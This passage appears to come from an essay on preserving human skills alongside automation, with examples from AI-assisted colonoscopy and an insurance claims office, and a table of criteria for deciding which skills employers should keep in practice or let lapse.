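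Parallel reading is harder when the person has to act at once and can't repeat the action, as when a pilot lands an aircraft. In colonoscopy, the AI could run silently while the doctor inspects a stretch of bowel, then show her what she missed before she moves on. This would protect the patient and give the doctor immediate feedback. But she might learn to rely on the second look, so researchers would need to test her without it.

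Some practice still has to happen on real cases. It makes sense to start with cases where a mistake would be small and reversible, such as the stained rug, and to leave the dangerous ones for simulation. But an officer who practises only on small claims won't be ready for a flooded house, so she also needs supervised work on difficult ones.

### Deciding which skills may lapse

All these practices take time that people could spend on something else, and some skills aren't worth it. An employer can decide by asking what the skill is for:

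- Would somebody have to do the task without the machine, and soon enough that there would be no time to relearn it?
- Does anyone need the skill to check the machine's work, or could another tool do the checking?
- Does practising it teach something else that people still need?

If the answer to all three is no, the employer has little reason to pay for practice, although people may want to keep the skill for its own sake. The table shows how the questions apply to the claims office.

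| Skill | Needed as a fallback? | Needed for checking? | Needed to learn something else? | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling a burst pipe from a slow leak | Yes | Yes | Yes, for harder claims | Regular unaided practice |
| Explaining a refusal | Yes | Yes, it exposes gaps in the reasons | Yes | Practise on a sample of claims |
| Remembering the standard wording of letters | No, a template will do | No | No | Let it lapse |
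| Adding up a payment by hand | No, a calculator will do | Only to notice an absurd total | Perhaps for beginners | Teach it, then let it fade |

The reason for keeping a skill also affects how many people need it. Everyone who checks drafts must be able to judge a leak, but a skill needed only as a fallback may be safely left to a small group who practise often, if there are enough of them to cover an outage.

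Whether trainees need to learn the old skill to do the newer work well is the hardest question to answer by reflection, because experts tend to assume that beginners must learn as they did. An employer could test this by teaching one group of trainees the old skill and another group only the newer work, then comparing how well both do the newer work. In the calculator studies, students who used calculators generally became better at mathematics, which is a reason not to assume that the old skill is necessary.

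Letting a skill lapse may be hard to reverse. Once the last person who has it retires, nobody can teach it, and written instructions may not be enough because, as Bainbridge argued, some knowledge develops only through use. A cautious employer would keep a few people in practice until the office has worked through a real or staged outage without needing the skill. The employer should also consider that the skill may be needed for reasons other than a breakdown. AccComp's accountants needed their old skill because the firm had decided to replace the software.
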